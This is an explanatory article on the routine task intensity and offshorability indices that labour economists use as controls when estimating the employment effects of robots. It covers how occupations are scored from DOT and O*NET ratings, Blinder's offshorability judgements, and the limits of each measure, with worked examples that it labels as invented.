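# Routine task intensity and offshorability indices as controls for technological change in labour-market studies

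## What the two indices are for

Routine task intensity (RTI) and offshorability are scores that labour economists give to occupations. RTI measures how much of an occupation's work follows explicit rules, relative to how much needs judgement or physical adaptability. Offshorability measures how easily workers in another country could do the job, whether or not any employer has moved it. Economists average these scores over the jobs in a region and add the averages to regressions as controls. The regressions often estimate the effect of industrial robots, and the controls are meant to keep the effects of office computing and offshoring out of that estimate.

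The two indices help researchers separate the effect of robots on employment from other changes that happen at the same time. Suppose a region lost several thousand jobs over fifteen years. In that time, its car-parts plants bought robots (reprogrammable machines that weld, paint and assemble without an operator), an insurance office replaced its filing clerks with software, a furniture maker closed under competition from Chinese imports, and a bank moved its back office to India. A researcher has to estimate how many of the lost jobs were due to the robots.

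Real US regions went through much the same mix of changes. In *Robots and Jobs*, a study of how robots affected US regions, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) list the other major trends there: imports from China and Mexico, offshoring, the decline of routine work and investment in information technology. Some of these were very large. In *Untangling Trade and Technology*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2015) estimate that China's share of US spending on goods rose from under 0.2 per cent in 1987 to 4.8 per cent in 2007.

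Suppose that one extra robot per thousand workers eliminates two jobs per thousand workers in a region, and that regions with one more robot per thousand workers also tend to have enough extra office software to eliminate a third. An economist who compares regions by their robots alone will attribute all three lost jobs to the robots. The size of this error depends on how much the omitted influence, here software, changes employment and on how closely it varies with robots across regions. If either is zero, there is no error. If the software had added jobs, the comparison would understate the job losses caused by robots.

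To separate the effect of robots on jobs from that of software, economists usually add a control variable to the regression, which holds another influence on the outcome fixed. When they control for exposure to software, they are in effect comparing regions that have similar software and different numbers of robots. If the measure of exposure is poor, the estimated effect of robots will still include part of the effect of software.

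### Comparing regions

In US studies the region is usually a commuting zone, a group of counties linked by commuting. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas* explains that county boundaries often follow politics and not the local economy. The agency's researchers therefore used census records of journeys to work to cluster counties that exchange many commuters. They drew 768 zones for 1980, 741 for 1990 and 709 for 2000. The 1990 set, described in Tolbert and Sizer's *U.S. Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas* (1996), became a standard one for economists. Autor, Dorn and Hanson use the 722 zones that cover the mainland, including rural areas.

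Comparing zones makes sense only if most people who lose work stay where they are. If they moved at once to places with more jobs, the damage would spread across the country and the zones would all look alike. Autor, Dorn and Hanson point to evidence that Americans move between cities and states slowly and incompletely when local demand for labour changes, and that the least educated adjust least. Counting jobs across a whole zone, rather than in a factory or industry, also has the advantage of including losses at the shops and builders that depended on laid-off workers' spending.

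Controls account for influences that researchers have measured. They do less to address the possibility that employers might choose when to buy robots for reasons that themselves affect jobs. For example, a firm might automate because its relations with its workforce have soured, and those bad relations might have reduced employment anyway. Economists address this problem with an instrumental variable, which affects robot adoption but affects local employment only through that adoption. They then use only the part of adoption that the instrument predicts. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the spread of robots through European industries, reasoning that an American firm's quarrel with its workers does not affect what European firms buy.

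Studies that use European robot adoption as an instrument for US adoption still need the controls. Industries that took up robots in both places may also have computerised their offices or sent work abroad in both places, and European robot adoption would then be correlated with those changes. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that such common shocks would compromise their strategy, and they test for them. Testing for them requires measures of how exposed each commuting zone was to computing and to offshoring.

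### Routine work and the computer

The measure of exposure to computing is based on the tasks that make up an occupation. A bookkeeper, for example, records payments, adds up columns, and rings customers about missing invoices. A computer can take over the first two tasks and leave the third to the bookkeeper. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) built its account of the labour market on this observation. Economists already knew that firms with more computers employed more graduates, a pattern they called skill-biased technical change, but the term did not explain what computers did that made graduates more useful.

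Autor, Levy and Murnane call a task routine if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules. They start with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by reading punched cards. Modern computers, like the loom, carry out stored instructions quickly and exactly. Both also work on symbols, which is why computers could move beyond the factory into the office. The difference is that the real cost of computing power has fallen more than a trillion-fold.

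Bookkeeping is the standard example of routine work, since it consists largely of recording and calculating according to fixed procedures. Watching the temperature on a steel finishing line and moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line are also routine. Repetitive work can still be non-routine, as mopping floors is, because the furniture differs from room to room and cleaners could not write down the rules by which they see it and work round it. Autor, Levy and Murnane treat work as non-routine when it fits the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark, "We can know more than we can tell".

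"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) gave driving through city traffic as an example of non-routine work, based on what computers could do at the time. Driverless taxis now do it in some cities. What counts as routine therefore changes with technology, and a score based on an older classification measures exposure to an older kind of computing. It also depends on the surroundings. A machine can fit a windscreen because each car arrives in the same position, and much work that seems to require adaptability can be programmed once somebody controls the setting.

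Management is the opposite case from bookkeeping. A manager resolves disagreements, plans, persuades and directs people. Under the 2003 account, computers do not replace this work but make it more productive, because timely market information leads to better decisions. Similarly, a thorough computer search improves a lawyer's research but does not write the argument.

The original scheme divided tasks into four groups, according to whether they were routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive. Later work usually combines these into three types. Routine tasks include all rule-following work, both cognitive and manual. Abstract tasks require solving problems, exercising judgement or directing others. Manual tasks require physical adaptability or in-person interaction but little formal education, as in cleaning or driving. The manual label can be confusing because repetitive assembly counts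 as routine, even though workers do it by hand.

From these distinctions comes the routinisation hypothesis: as computing gets cheaper, employers hand routine tasks to machines and want more of the work that machines cannot do. Autor, Levy and Murnane set it out in a small model in which output Q depends on routine labour R, computer capital C and non-routine labour N:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

The number β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine tasks in production. R and C are added together because the model treats a computer as a perfect substitute for a person at routine work. Employers therefore will not pay more for routine labour than the same work costs by computer, so pay for routine work falls in step with the price of computing. Firms use more routine work in total, but all of the increase comes from computers. Because the formula multiplies the routine part by the non-routine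 part, this increase makes an hour of non-routine work more valuable. Relative pay for non-routine work rises, and workers who were nearly indifferent between the two kinds move into it.

The argument assumes perfect substitution for simplicity, but it needs only that computers replace people more readily in routine tasks than in other tasks. The formal model leaves out manual tasks such as cleaning, on which cheap computing was expected to have little effect, good or bad.

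For a control variable, the useful prediction is which industries will invest most in computers. All industries face the same computer price, but those with a low β, where routine tasks weigh heavily, have more work that computers can do and so invest more as the price falls. β cannot be observed directly, so the amount of routine work in an industry before computers spread is used in its place. Economists later applied the idea to places. A zone with many clerks and machine operators in 1980 had more work for computers to take over than one with many nurses, so its job mix in that year predicts how strongly computerisation would affect it.

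### Work that can move abroad

Offshoring needs a separate forecast because a firm asks a different question when it considers moving a job to another country. IZA World of Labor's *Offshoring and the migration of jobs* gives two motives for such moves, access to foreign customers and lower production costs. Public argument is mostly about lower costs. Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, distinguishes offshoring from outsourcing, though the two words are often used interchangeably. A company that moves a call centre to its own subsidiary in Manila has offshored it, while one that hires a cleaning contractor from the next town has outsourced the cleaning without moving any job abroad.

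Factories have moved abroad for decades, since most goods can be shipped. Services became movable more recently, with cheap telecommunications and the entry of India and China into the world economy. Blinder divides services into personal ones, such as taxi driving, which need physical presence or face-to-face contact, and impersonal ones, such as data entry, which a worker can deliver electronically from far away with little loss of quality. These are the two ends of a continuum. An architect or a college professor, for example, could work from abroad, but the service would be worse.

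A job's skill level does not determine whether it can be offshored. Janitors and surgeons both have to be where the customer is, while call-centre operators and scientists often do not. In Blinder's account, a job is tied to a place if the work has to be done at a particular site, such as a farm or an amusement park, or if the worker has to meet the person served.

### Where the two ideas part

Routine jobs are often offshorable as well, because instructions precise enough for a machine are usually precise enough for a worker abroad to follow without on-site supervision. IZA World of Labor describes bookkeeping and clerical work as codified work that can go either to software or to foreign staff. But the overlap is partial, as some jobs are only routine or only offshorable, and others are neither.

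| | Could be done from abroad | Tied to the site |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Data entry, bookkeeping | Monitoring a nuclear power plant |
| Not routine | Reading X-rays, writing computer code, editing manuscripts | Surgery, child care, arguing a case in court |

Autor, Dorn and Hanson use Homer Simpson's job as a safety inspector at a nuclear plant as an example of work that is routine but not offshorable, because he follows set procedures and has to be at the plant to do so. Reading X-rays is their example of the reverse. A radiologist relies on years of training and has no complete set of rules to follow, but the image can be sent anywhere in seconds. However, Blinder cites work by Levy and Yu that treats the offshoring of radiology as an urban myth, so reading X-rays is a fair example of work that could be offshored but a poor example of work that has been.

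Economists disagree about how readily firms can offshore skilled work. According to IZA World of Labor, firms are less likely to offshore abstract tasks because workers who can do them are scarce in low-income countries. Blinder thinks the need for physical presence is a better guide to whether a job can be offshored than how routine it is, and he lists statistical analysis and programming among the skilled work that firms could offshore. The disagreement is partly about timing, since scarcity abroad limits how much skilled work firms can move at a given time, whereas Blinder asks which work they could move over a decade or two. He expects the supply of qualified workers in India and China to grow dramatically.

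A robot study needs both indices as controls. A region of software firms and a region of filing clerks may be equally exposed to offshoring but differ greatly in their exposure to office automation. Controlling only for routine work leaves the software firms' exposure to offshoring in the error term, while controlling only for offshorability misses the clerks who lost their work to machines.

### Why ratings stand in for direct data

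Counting the computers in each zone and the jobs that left it would be simpler than using indices, but counts of offshored jobs barely exist. Blinder wrote in 2007 that no one knew how many US jobs had gone abroad, and found the data too thin to estimate even the probability that a given occupation would move abroad. According to IZA World of Labor, detailed information on the tasks and skills of offshore workers is virtually unavailable.

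Data on computers are better, though the public data are sparse by region. Autor, Levy and Murnane used a national survey that asked people whether they used a computer at work. Their 1997 sample of 56,247 workers was large enough to compare industries, but spread over 722 commuting zones it would average fewer than eighty workers a zone. Private surveys of firms do cover individual zones, and Autor, Dorn and Hanson cite earlier work by Autor and Dorn on how quickly different zones adopted workplace computing.

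Data on occupations are much easier to find. The census asks a large sample of people everywhere what job they do, and government analysts have rated what each occupation requires. Researchers can combine the two to describe the work done in every zone in the country, including in years before the technology arrived. Having data from those earlier years matters as much as convenience. A prosperous zone may buy more computers because it is prosperous, so a count of its computers partly reflects the outcome the researcher wants to explain. The mix of jobs at the start of the period cannot reflect later booms and slumps, although it may be related to other features of a zone that shape its later growth.

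The limitation of this approach is that the ratings describe what could happen to a job. Two zones with the same share of clerks get the same score even if employers in one bought software to replace their clerks and employers in the other kept theirs.

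## Scoring occupations for routine task intensity

Most regional studies use the version of RTI from Autor and Dorn's *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs...* (2013). Autor and Dorn reduced government ratings of what jobs require to three scores for each occupation (routine, manual and abstract) and combined them in one formula. Each step involves a choice, and some choices change which occupations appear most exposed to computers.

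### From job ratings to three scores

The US Department of Labor first published its Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT) in 1939 to help employment offices place people in jobs. Its examiners watched people at their workplaces and rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 characteristics, such as training time and physical demands. Autor and Dorn used the 1977 edition, which describes work before personal computers reached the office.

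Autor, Levy and Murnane chose five of the 44 ratings by reading the definitions, comparing average ratings across occupations and checking the examples in the examiners' handbook. Autor and Dorn later sorted the same five into three groups.

| Score | DOT item | What the item rates | Examples from the handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Set limits, tolerances, or standards | Working to exact limits | Running a billing machine, checking bottles with gauges |
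| Routine | Finger dexterity | Handling small objects quickly or accurately | Fixing hands to watch faces, packing eggs |
| Manual | Eye-hand-foot coordination | Moving hands and feet together in response to what one sees | Driving a bus, pruning trees |
| Abstract | Direction, control, and planning | Taking responsibility for an activity | Prosecuting a case, commanding a fishing crew |
| Abstract | Mathematics | The level of mathematics the job needs | Computing interest, analysing aircraft designs |

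Each score runs from 0 to 10. The routine and abstract scores are each the simple average of two different items, and the manual score is the remaining item.

The census has a few hundred occupations, far fewer than the DOT, so researchers have to average the DOT ratings within each census occupation. Autor, Levy and Murnane used a national survey from April 1971 in which experts had given DOT codes to 60,441 workers. The 411 census occupations in that survey covered 3,886 different DOT jobs. For each census occupation, they averaged the workers' ratings separately for men and women, who often did different DOT jobs within the same occupation. They then used a second sample, of 122,141 people with both 1970 and 1980 occupation codes, to carry the averages over to the 1980 census.

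Autor and Dorn built on this match, so an occupation's score reflects the detailed jobs that its members held in 1971, and specialisms that appeared later carry no weight. Consoli, Marin and colleagues (2022), in *Routinization, within-occupation task changes and long-run employment dynamics*, give every detailed job title equal weight so that new titles count, but a title with a few hundred holders then counts as much as one with a million.

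### The formula

Autor and Dorn combine the three scores as follows, where ln is the natural logarithm:

RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing, so RTI is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the routine score to the product of the manual and abstract scores. A hypothetical clerk who scores 7 for routine tasks, 1 for manual and 2 for abstract has a ratio of 7 ÷ (1 × 2) = 3.5 and an RTI of 1.25. A hypothetical driver who scores 2 for routine, 6 for manual and 1.5 for abstract has a ratio of 0.22 and an RTI of −1.50. A hypothetical manager who scores 2 for routine, 0.5 for manual and 8 for abstract has a ratio of 0.5 and an RTI of −0.69.

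The driver and the manager have the same routine score, but the driver's RTI is lower because driving needs so much physical coordination. A negative RTI means only that the routine score is smaller than the product of the abstract and manual scores, not that the job has no routine tasks. The cutoff at zero has no special meaning because it depends on the scale. If Autor and Dorn had used a scale of 0 to 100, every occupation's RTI would be 2.30 lower and the ranking would be the same.

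The routine task intensity index ranks occupations more reliably than it measures the distances between them. Autor, Levy and Murnane warned that the DOT ratings have no natural scale, and they converted them into percentile ranks for their own analysis. Taking logarithms of the ratings treats a rise from 1 to 2 as equal to a rise from 4 to 8, and nothing in the examiners' method guarantees that. Researchers reduce this problem by using only the ranking at the next stage, usually to identify the occupations in the top third.

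Very low scores can even change the ranking of occupations. Suppose the examiners had rated the invented manager at 0.05 for manual tasks instead of 0.5. Both scores mean the job needs almost no physical coordination, but the lower one raises RTI by ln(10), or 2.30. The manager would rise from −0.69 to 1.61 and overtake the clerk without doing any more routine work. If the manual score were zero, RTI would be undefined, because zero has no logarithm.

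Autor and Dorn therefore set a floor under the manual and abstract scores, raising any score below the 5th percentile of workers to the score at that percentile. If the manual floor were 0.5, the manager would stay at −0.69 whether the examiners had written 0.5, 0.05 or 0. The 5th percentile is a matter of judgement, and a different choice would change the index for the office and professional jobs at the floor.

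### Which occupations score high

Butchers and meat cutters come first in Autor and Dorn's ranking of large occupations, but most of the others near the top are clerical workers, such as secretaries, payroll clerks, bank tellers, file clerks and typists. Pharmacists also rank near the top, presumably because they measure doses to exact standards and handle small objects, though few people would call their work routine. Bus drivers, taxi drivers, waiters and truck drivers rank at the bottom.

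Autor and Dorn also compare broad groups of occupations with the average for all jobs.

| Group | Routine score | Manual score | Abstract score | RTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical and retail sales | Above | Below | Below | Above |
| Production and craft | Above | Below | Above | Above |
| Machine operators and assemblers | Above | Above | Below | Above |
| Transport, construction, mechanics, mining and farming | Above | Above | Below | Below |
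| Managers, professionals and technicians | Below | Below | Above | Below |
| Services such as cleaning and caring | Below | Above | Below | Below |

When Autor and Dorn rank occupations by average pay in 1980, jobs with high RTI are most common in the middle and less common at both ends. Their explanation of job polarisation, the growth of high-paid and low-paid work at the expense of the jobs in between, depends on this pattern. If computers replace routine tasks, middle-paid work should shrink.

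Some of the peak in the middle comes from the formula rather than the routine ratings. If the invented clerk had a routine score of 2, the same as the driver and the manager, the clerk's RTI would fall to 0. It would still be the highest of the three, because office work needs little physical coordination or abstract thinking. Subtracting the manual and abstract terms lowers the scores of low-paid service jobs, which are manual, and of well-paid jobs, which are abstract.

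Other measures find routine work in different occupations. Fernández Macías and Hurley (2017), in *Routine-biased technical change and job polarization in Europe*, built a score from their own task items, mostly about repetition and monotony, and did not find the predicted peak in the middle of the skill range. Consoli and colleagues divide clerical and manual-dexterity ratings by mathematics and language ratings, and do not subtract physical coordination. On their index, blue-collar jobs averaged 0.44 in 1980, service jobs 0.35, clerical jobs 0.19 and abstract jobs −0.32. Service workers thus score higher than clerks, although they have below-average RTI in Autor and Dorn's table.

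### Do the items measure routine work?

Work is routine when it follows explicit rules, but none of the five DOT items rates this directly. Haslberger (2021), in *Rethinking the measurement of occupational task content*, argues that the two routine items miss the concept, especially its element of repetition. For example, musicians and craft workers need finger dexterity, but their work is neither repetitive nor easy to program. Haslberger suspects that researchers chose the items to fit jobs they already regarded as routine.

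The objection is stronger against finger dexterity than against "set limits, tolerances, or standards". Exact standards have some connection to rules, since someone who can state the permitted width of a bottle neck has already written part of a machine's instructions. Haslberger's own index, based on a European survey of workers, includes a question on whether the job involves meeting precise quality standards. Haslberger distinguishes meeting standards, which suggests codified work, from enforcing them on others, which skilled supervisors do.

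Autor, Levy and Murnane defended the items on the practical ground that they predict where computers were adopted. For 140 industries, they calculated the two routine items as a share of all five in 1960, without taking logarithms. An industry whose routine share was 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked 19 percentile points higher in computer use in 1997, which corresponds to about 13 percentage points more of its workers using a computer. The routine share accounted for about a tenth of the variation between industries, so it does predict computer use, but only weakly.

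They tested each item separately, asking whether industries that took up computers faster also moved away from occupations rated high on it. For "set limits, tolerances, or standards", faster computer uptake was associated with such a shift in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, but there was no significant link in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. For finger dexterity the link was clear only in the 1990s, when an industry whose computer use rose by 10 percentage points more shifted about 2.5 percentile points further away from finger-dexterity work. In the two decades before, the corresponding shift was about 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

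Autor, Levy and Murnane also replaced each single item with a blend of four related ones, using principal components, a statistical method that extracts what the four have in common. The blend for manual routine work, which added ratings for motor coordination, perception of shapes and general manual dexterity, did better than finger dexterity alone and was linked to computer use in all three decades. The blend for cognitive routine work did worse than "set limits, tolerances, or standards", and its link was significant only in the 1990s. The signs mostly agreed with the main results, but they concluded that the choice of variables does matter. Finger dexterity still makes up half of the routine score in the standard RTI.

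### Subtracting manual tasks

RTI subtracts manual tasks because it is a relative measure. If a job consists of driving a van and filling in delivery slips, a computer that handles the slips leaves most of the job in place, which the routine score alone would not reflect. But factory work often combines routine tasks with physical ones, so the subtraction also lowers the scores of workers whom machines have replaced in large numbers.

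Leaving out the manual term, which gives a two-factor score of ln(routine) − ln(abstract), shows how much that term affects the results. The figures below use the same three invented occupations and add an invented machine operator.

| Invented occupation | Routine | Manual | Abstract | RTI | Two-factor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Machine operator | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.85 | 1.95 |
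| Driver | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | −1.50 | 0.29 |
| Manager | 2 | 0.5 | 8 | −0.69 | −1.39 |

With the manual term, the clerk ranks above the machine operator, though both have the same routine score and the operator does less abstract work. Without the manual term, the operator ranks well above the clerk. The driver also moves above the manager, because the two-factor score has the weakness of making jobs that need little abstract thinking look routine, even if no computer of the period could do them.

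The better version depends on what the researcher wants to control for. The full formula may suit a control for office software, since it ranks clerks above machine operators. As a control for all programmable machines, including those in factories, it understates exposure where operators and assemblers are common.

### Offices and factories in one number

Averaging the two routine items can also hide differences in which technology threatens a job. A hypothetical filing clerk who scores 10 for exact standards and 4 for finger dexterity gets a routine score of 7, as does an assembler who scores 4 and 10. If their manual and abstract scores also match, they have the same RTI, though software threatens the clerk's job and industrial machinery threatens the assembler's.

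Routine cognitive and routine manual work declined at different times. Autor, Levy and Murnane find that the use of routine cognitive tasks in the US economy fell by 8.7 percentile points between 1970 and 1998. The use of routine manual tasks rose in the 1970s but fell by 4.3 points over the whole period. Consoli and colleagues find that clerical jobs became steadily less routine from 1980 to 2010, whereas blue-collar jobs changed mainly in the 2000s. They link this to a first wave of computing that replaced clerical tasks in services and a later one that automated manual tasks in industry.

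Cavounidis, Dicandia and colleagues, in *The Nature of Technological Change 1960-2016*, treat finger dexterity and routine cognitive skill as separate skills. They infer from workers' moves between jobs that the productivity of both grew rapidly over six decades, while that of abstract and social skills grew slowly. In their account, a better typewriter let each typist produce more pages rather than taking over the typist's task, so a firm might need fewer typists even if it wanted more typing. For a control variable, it often makes little difference whether machines replace typists or make them more productive, since places with many typists are exposed either way. The two accounts differ on what happens to the workers who remain, because a machine that makes a skill more productive can raise demand for it.

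### Jobs that change while their scores stay fixed

The Department of Labor's career handbook for 1976 described secretaries as people who type, take shorthand and deal with callers. The 2000 edition described them as training new staff, doing research on the internet and learning new office technology, and noted that they had taken over work that managers once did. An RTI score based on the 1977 DOT is the same for secretaries in both years.

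Autor, Levy and Murnane could test how common changes in tasks within occupations were because the Department of Labor revised the Dictionary of Occupational Titles in 1991. Its analysts re-examined the jobs they expected to have changed most, and their revisions affected occupations that accounted for 73 per cent of employment. Occupations where computer use grew faster lost more of their "set limits, tolerances, or standards" content between the two editions, but their finger-dexterity ratings showed no such link. Autor, Levy and Murnane treated unrevised jobs as unchanged, so they probably understate how much work changed. Even so, they attribute almost 40 per cent of the computer's contribution to rising demand for graduates after 1980 to changes within occupations whose names stayed the same.

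Extending the comparison past 1991 is harder because O*NET, the database that replaced the DOT, has about 400 rating scales, compared with the DOT's 44. Consoli and colleagues looked for items with similar names, descriptions and scales in both databases, and kept four of 16 candidates: clerical perception, manual dexterity, mathematics and language. They scored 322 occupations in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010. Neither of Autor and Dorn's routine items is among the four, so the resulting index is not an updated RTI.

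On this index, the routine content of US work fell by 0.166 between 1980 and 2010. Changes within occupations account for 37 per cent of the fall, the movement of workers between occupations for 40 per cent, and the shift between industries for the rest. Occupations themselves became slightly more routine in the 1980s. Changes within them then made up two-thirds of the decline in the 1990s and about a third in the 2000s.

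The figure for the 1990s needs care because the data switch from the DOT to O*NET in that decade, and some items in the two databases match only loosely. The DOT's clerical perception is the ability to spot errors in text and figures, while the matching O*NET item rates knowledge of office procedures. Of the four items, only this one has an average that differs significantly between the databases. Abstract occupations became much less routine in the 1990s (−0.175), then regained most of the loss in the 2000s (+0.140). Consoli and colleagues say this swing could reflect either real change or a limit of their measure.

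Two checks make it less likely that the switch explains everything. The average of the combined index does not differ significantly across the break, and the main results hold with a later version of O*NET that relies mostly on worker surveys. Research that does not depend on the DOT or O*NET also found changes within occupations. Spitz-Oener's work on Germany from 1979 to 1999, based on worker surveys, found large changes, and a study of the wording of US job advertisements found that such changes sped up in the 1990s.

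Fixed scores can give the wrong direction of change. In *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, Freeman, Ganguli and Handel split the change in O*NET ratings between 2005 and 2015 into a part from changes within occupations and a part from workers moving between occupations. The average rating for time spent making repetitive motions rose slightly, from 3.25 to 3.28 on a five-point scale. Workers moving out of repetitive occupations lowered the average by 0.018, but occupations becoming more repetitive raised it by 0.036. A researcher using fixed scores would have measured only the fall. These changes are small and are not evidence of a large trend in either direction.

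Consoli and colleagues also found that, among occupations that started with similar routine content, those whose routine content fell more had faster growth in employment and wages over the three decades. Two occupations with the same RTI in 1980 could therefore grow at quite different rates, depending on whether the job could be reorganised around the computer.

Newer scores are not necessarily a better control. Like a count of computers, a score from 2000 partly reflects what employers bought, because computers had helped to change secretaries' duties. Scores from 1977 avoid this problem for a study that starts in 1980. Using them in a study that starts in 1990 means assuming that thirteen years of office computing had not changed the tasks within any occupation, and the errors are likely to be largest for the occupations that computerised fastest.

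## Scoring occupations for offshorability

Neither the DOT nor O*NET rates whether someone abroad could do a job. Economists infer it from their own judgement, workers' answers in surveys, O*NET ratings of related features such as personal contact, or where an occupation's jobs cluster. Regional studies mostly use a score built from O*NET ratings, because it covers nearly every occupation and other researchers can reproduce it. The other methods help identify errors in that score.

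### Judging occupations one by one

Blinder first tried to calculate offshorability from O*NET ratings but gave up. One promising item rates the importance of communicating with people outside the organisation, but it covers telephone calls and email as well as meetings. Editors and telemarketers therefore score highly on it, although both can work from almost anywhere. Blinder and a research assistant instead read the O*NET descriptions of 817 occupations and used their own judgement to score, from 0 to 100, how well a worker could do each job from abroad.

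The scoring began with up to three questions about each occupation. Does the worker have to be near a particular place in the United States? If not, does the worker have to be with the rest of the work unit, as factory workers do? If so, does the whole unit have to be in the United States? The answers put each occupation in one of four categories.

| Category | Where the work has to happen | Examples | Score | US jobs in 2004 |
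|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Highly offshorable | Anywhere | Data entry keyers, programmers | 76–100 | 8.2 million |
| II. Offshorable | With the work unit, which could move abroad | Factory workers, credit analysts | 51–75 | 20.7 million |
| III. Non-offshorable | With the work unit, which has to stay in the US | Radio announcers, shipping clerks | 26–50 | 8.8 million |
| IV. Highly non-offshorable | At a particular US location | Child care workers, taxi drivers | 0–25 | 92.6 million |

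Within a category, Blinder scored occupations by their tasks and by how much they depended on personal contact. Financial analysts got 76, since their most important activities are analysing and processing data. Sales managers got 26, because influencing customers and motivating staff matter much more in their work. The scores only rank occupations, so data entry (100) is more offshorable than medical transcription (95), but the size of the gap has no meaning.

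The share of jobs at risk depends on the cutoff score. Categories I and II contained 22.2 per cent of US jobs in 2004. Lowering the cutoff to 37 raises the share to 25.6 per cent, and including all of Category III raises it to 29.0 per cent. Blinder's best guess was 26 to 29 per cent. These jobs could face foreign competition within a decade or two, but he expected only a fraction of them to move abroad.

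Blinder also hired a human resources professional to score the occupations independently. The two agreed on whether a job was offshorable in 587 of 799 cases. Blinder described this as roughly 80 per cent agreement, but the counts in his table give 73 per cent. They agreed much less on how to rank the offshorable jobs. Among the 202 occupations that both considered offshorable, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.38, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

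A mechanical index that Blinder built from five O*NET ratings matched his ranking even less well, with a correlation of 0.16. It ranked telemarketers 208th out of 259 occupations, while Blinder had them tied for 8th. He acknowledged that a sceptic could use the low correlation to doubt his judgement instead of the index, but his judgement is clearly better on telemarketers.

### Asking workers and coders

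A single score for an occupation hides differences among its workers, since only some secretaries, for example, could do their jobs from another country. Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, therefore collected data on individual jobs. In June and July 2008, they surveyed 2,513 members of the US labour force aged 18 and over by telephone. The response rate was 17.9 per cent, which was normal for such surveys, and they weighted the answers to match the population.

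Blinder and Krueger measured offshorability in three ways. First, interviewers asked people directly whether they could do their work at a remote location or had to be physically present. Second, Blinder and Krueger inferred offshorability from answers to questions about how much face-to-face contact the job involved with people other than colleagues, how much of the work the person could do elsewhere and send in, and how much quality would suffer as a result. Third, professional coders read each person's description of their occupation and duties and rated the job on a five-point scale from "not offshorable" to "easily offshorable".

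According to the direct question, 25.3 per cent of jobs were offshorable, compared with 27.5 per cent on the inferred measure and about 23 per cent on the coders' ratings. *Offshoring, Reshoring, and the Evolving Geography of Jobs* (Broecke, 2024) lists other estimates from 11 to 38 per cent. One of the lowest counted only occupations that firms had already begun to offshore or were planning to offshore.

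Any two of Blinder and Krueger's measures agree on 70 to 79 per cent of jobs. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because most jobs are not offshorable on any measure. Two people who each labelled a random quarter of jobs offshorable would agree on 62.5 per cent of all jobs. The kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47 between the two measures based on workers' answers and only 0.19 between the coders and the direct question. The survey therefore gives better evidence on how many jobs are offshorable than on which ones.

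Blinder and Krueger also asked how much of the working day was spent on short, repetitive tasks. They were surprised to find that routine work was no more offshorable than other work. On the direct question, 18.3 per cent of the more repetitive jobs were offshorable, compared with 32.2 per cent of the rest. The gap was similar on the inferred measure, and there was essentially no difference in the coders' ratings. But repetitive work, such as mopping floors, does not always follow explicit rules. The finding also concerns individual jobs, so the same regions could still score high on both indices.

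### Building a score from O*NET ratings

In *Occupational Tasks and Changes in the Wage Structure*, Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux built the two scores that most regional studies use to control for offshorability. One measures face-to-face contact and the other on-site work, the two features that Blinder thought kept a job from being offshored.

O*NET rates each work activity for importance (how much it matters in the job) and level (how advanced a form of it the job requires). Firpo and colleagues combine the two as importance^(2/3) × level^(1/3), using weights that Blinder had chosen arbitrarily, and add up the results. For face-to-face discussions, O*NET records only how often they happen, so Firpo and colleagues instead multiply the frequency of each answer by its value.

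The table below applies the method to a call-centre operator. All the ratings are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| Score | Item | Importance | Level | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face | Face-to-face discussions | – | – | 25 |
| Face-to-face | Establishing and maintaining relationships | 64 | 27 | 48 |
| Face-to-face | Assisting and caring for others | 27 | 8 | 18 |
| Face-to-face | Working directly with the public | 64 | 64 | 64 |
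| Face-to-face | Coaching and developing others | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| On-site | Inspecting equipment, structures or material | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| On-site | Handling and moving objects | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| On-site | Controlling machines and processes | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| On-site | Operating vehicles or equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On-site | Repairing mechanical equipment (half weight) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On-site | Repairing electronic equipment (half weight) | 8 | 8 | 4 |

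For relationships, for example, 64^(2/3) is 16 and 27^(1/3) is 3, so the contribution is 48. The face-to-face score is 163 and the on-site score is 20. Autor and Dorn average the two scores and reverse the sign, so a higher number means a more offshorable job. The operator's result is −91.5, which is meaningful only relative to other occupations. An invented machine operator scoring 98 for face-to-face and 227 for on-site would get −162.5 and rank as less offshorable.

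The example also shows why Blinder distrusted mechanical scores. The item for working with the public contributes 64 of the operator's 163 points for face-to-face contact, even though the operator deals with the public by telephone. Without that item, the final score would be −59.5.

Acemoglu and Autor's *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011) uses a shorter list and combines the items into a single score. It keeps face-to-face discussions, caring for others and working with the public from the contact items, and inspecting equipment, handling objects and the two kinds of repair from the on-site items. It drops coaching and building relationships, which makes sense because many office workers do both with colleagues they could reach by telephone. It also drops operating vehicles, which makes drivers look more offshorable than they are.

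Unlike Autor and Dorn, Firpo and colleagues also treated decision-making as a feature that kept jobs at home. They used these measures to study how US wages changed between 1976 and 2012. For each part of the wage distribution, they separated the effects of education, experience and unions from the effects of changes in what employers paid for different kinds of task. Between 1988–90 and 2000–02, the pay gap between men at the 90th percentile and men at the median grew by about 9 per cent. Changes in pay for offshorable work accounted for 29 per cent of that growth, and changes in pay for work exposed to technology for 40 per cent.

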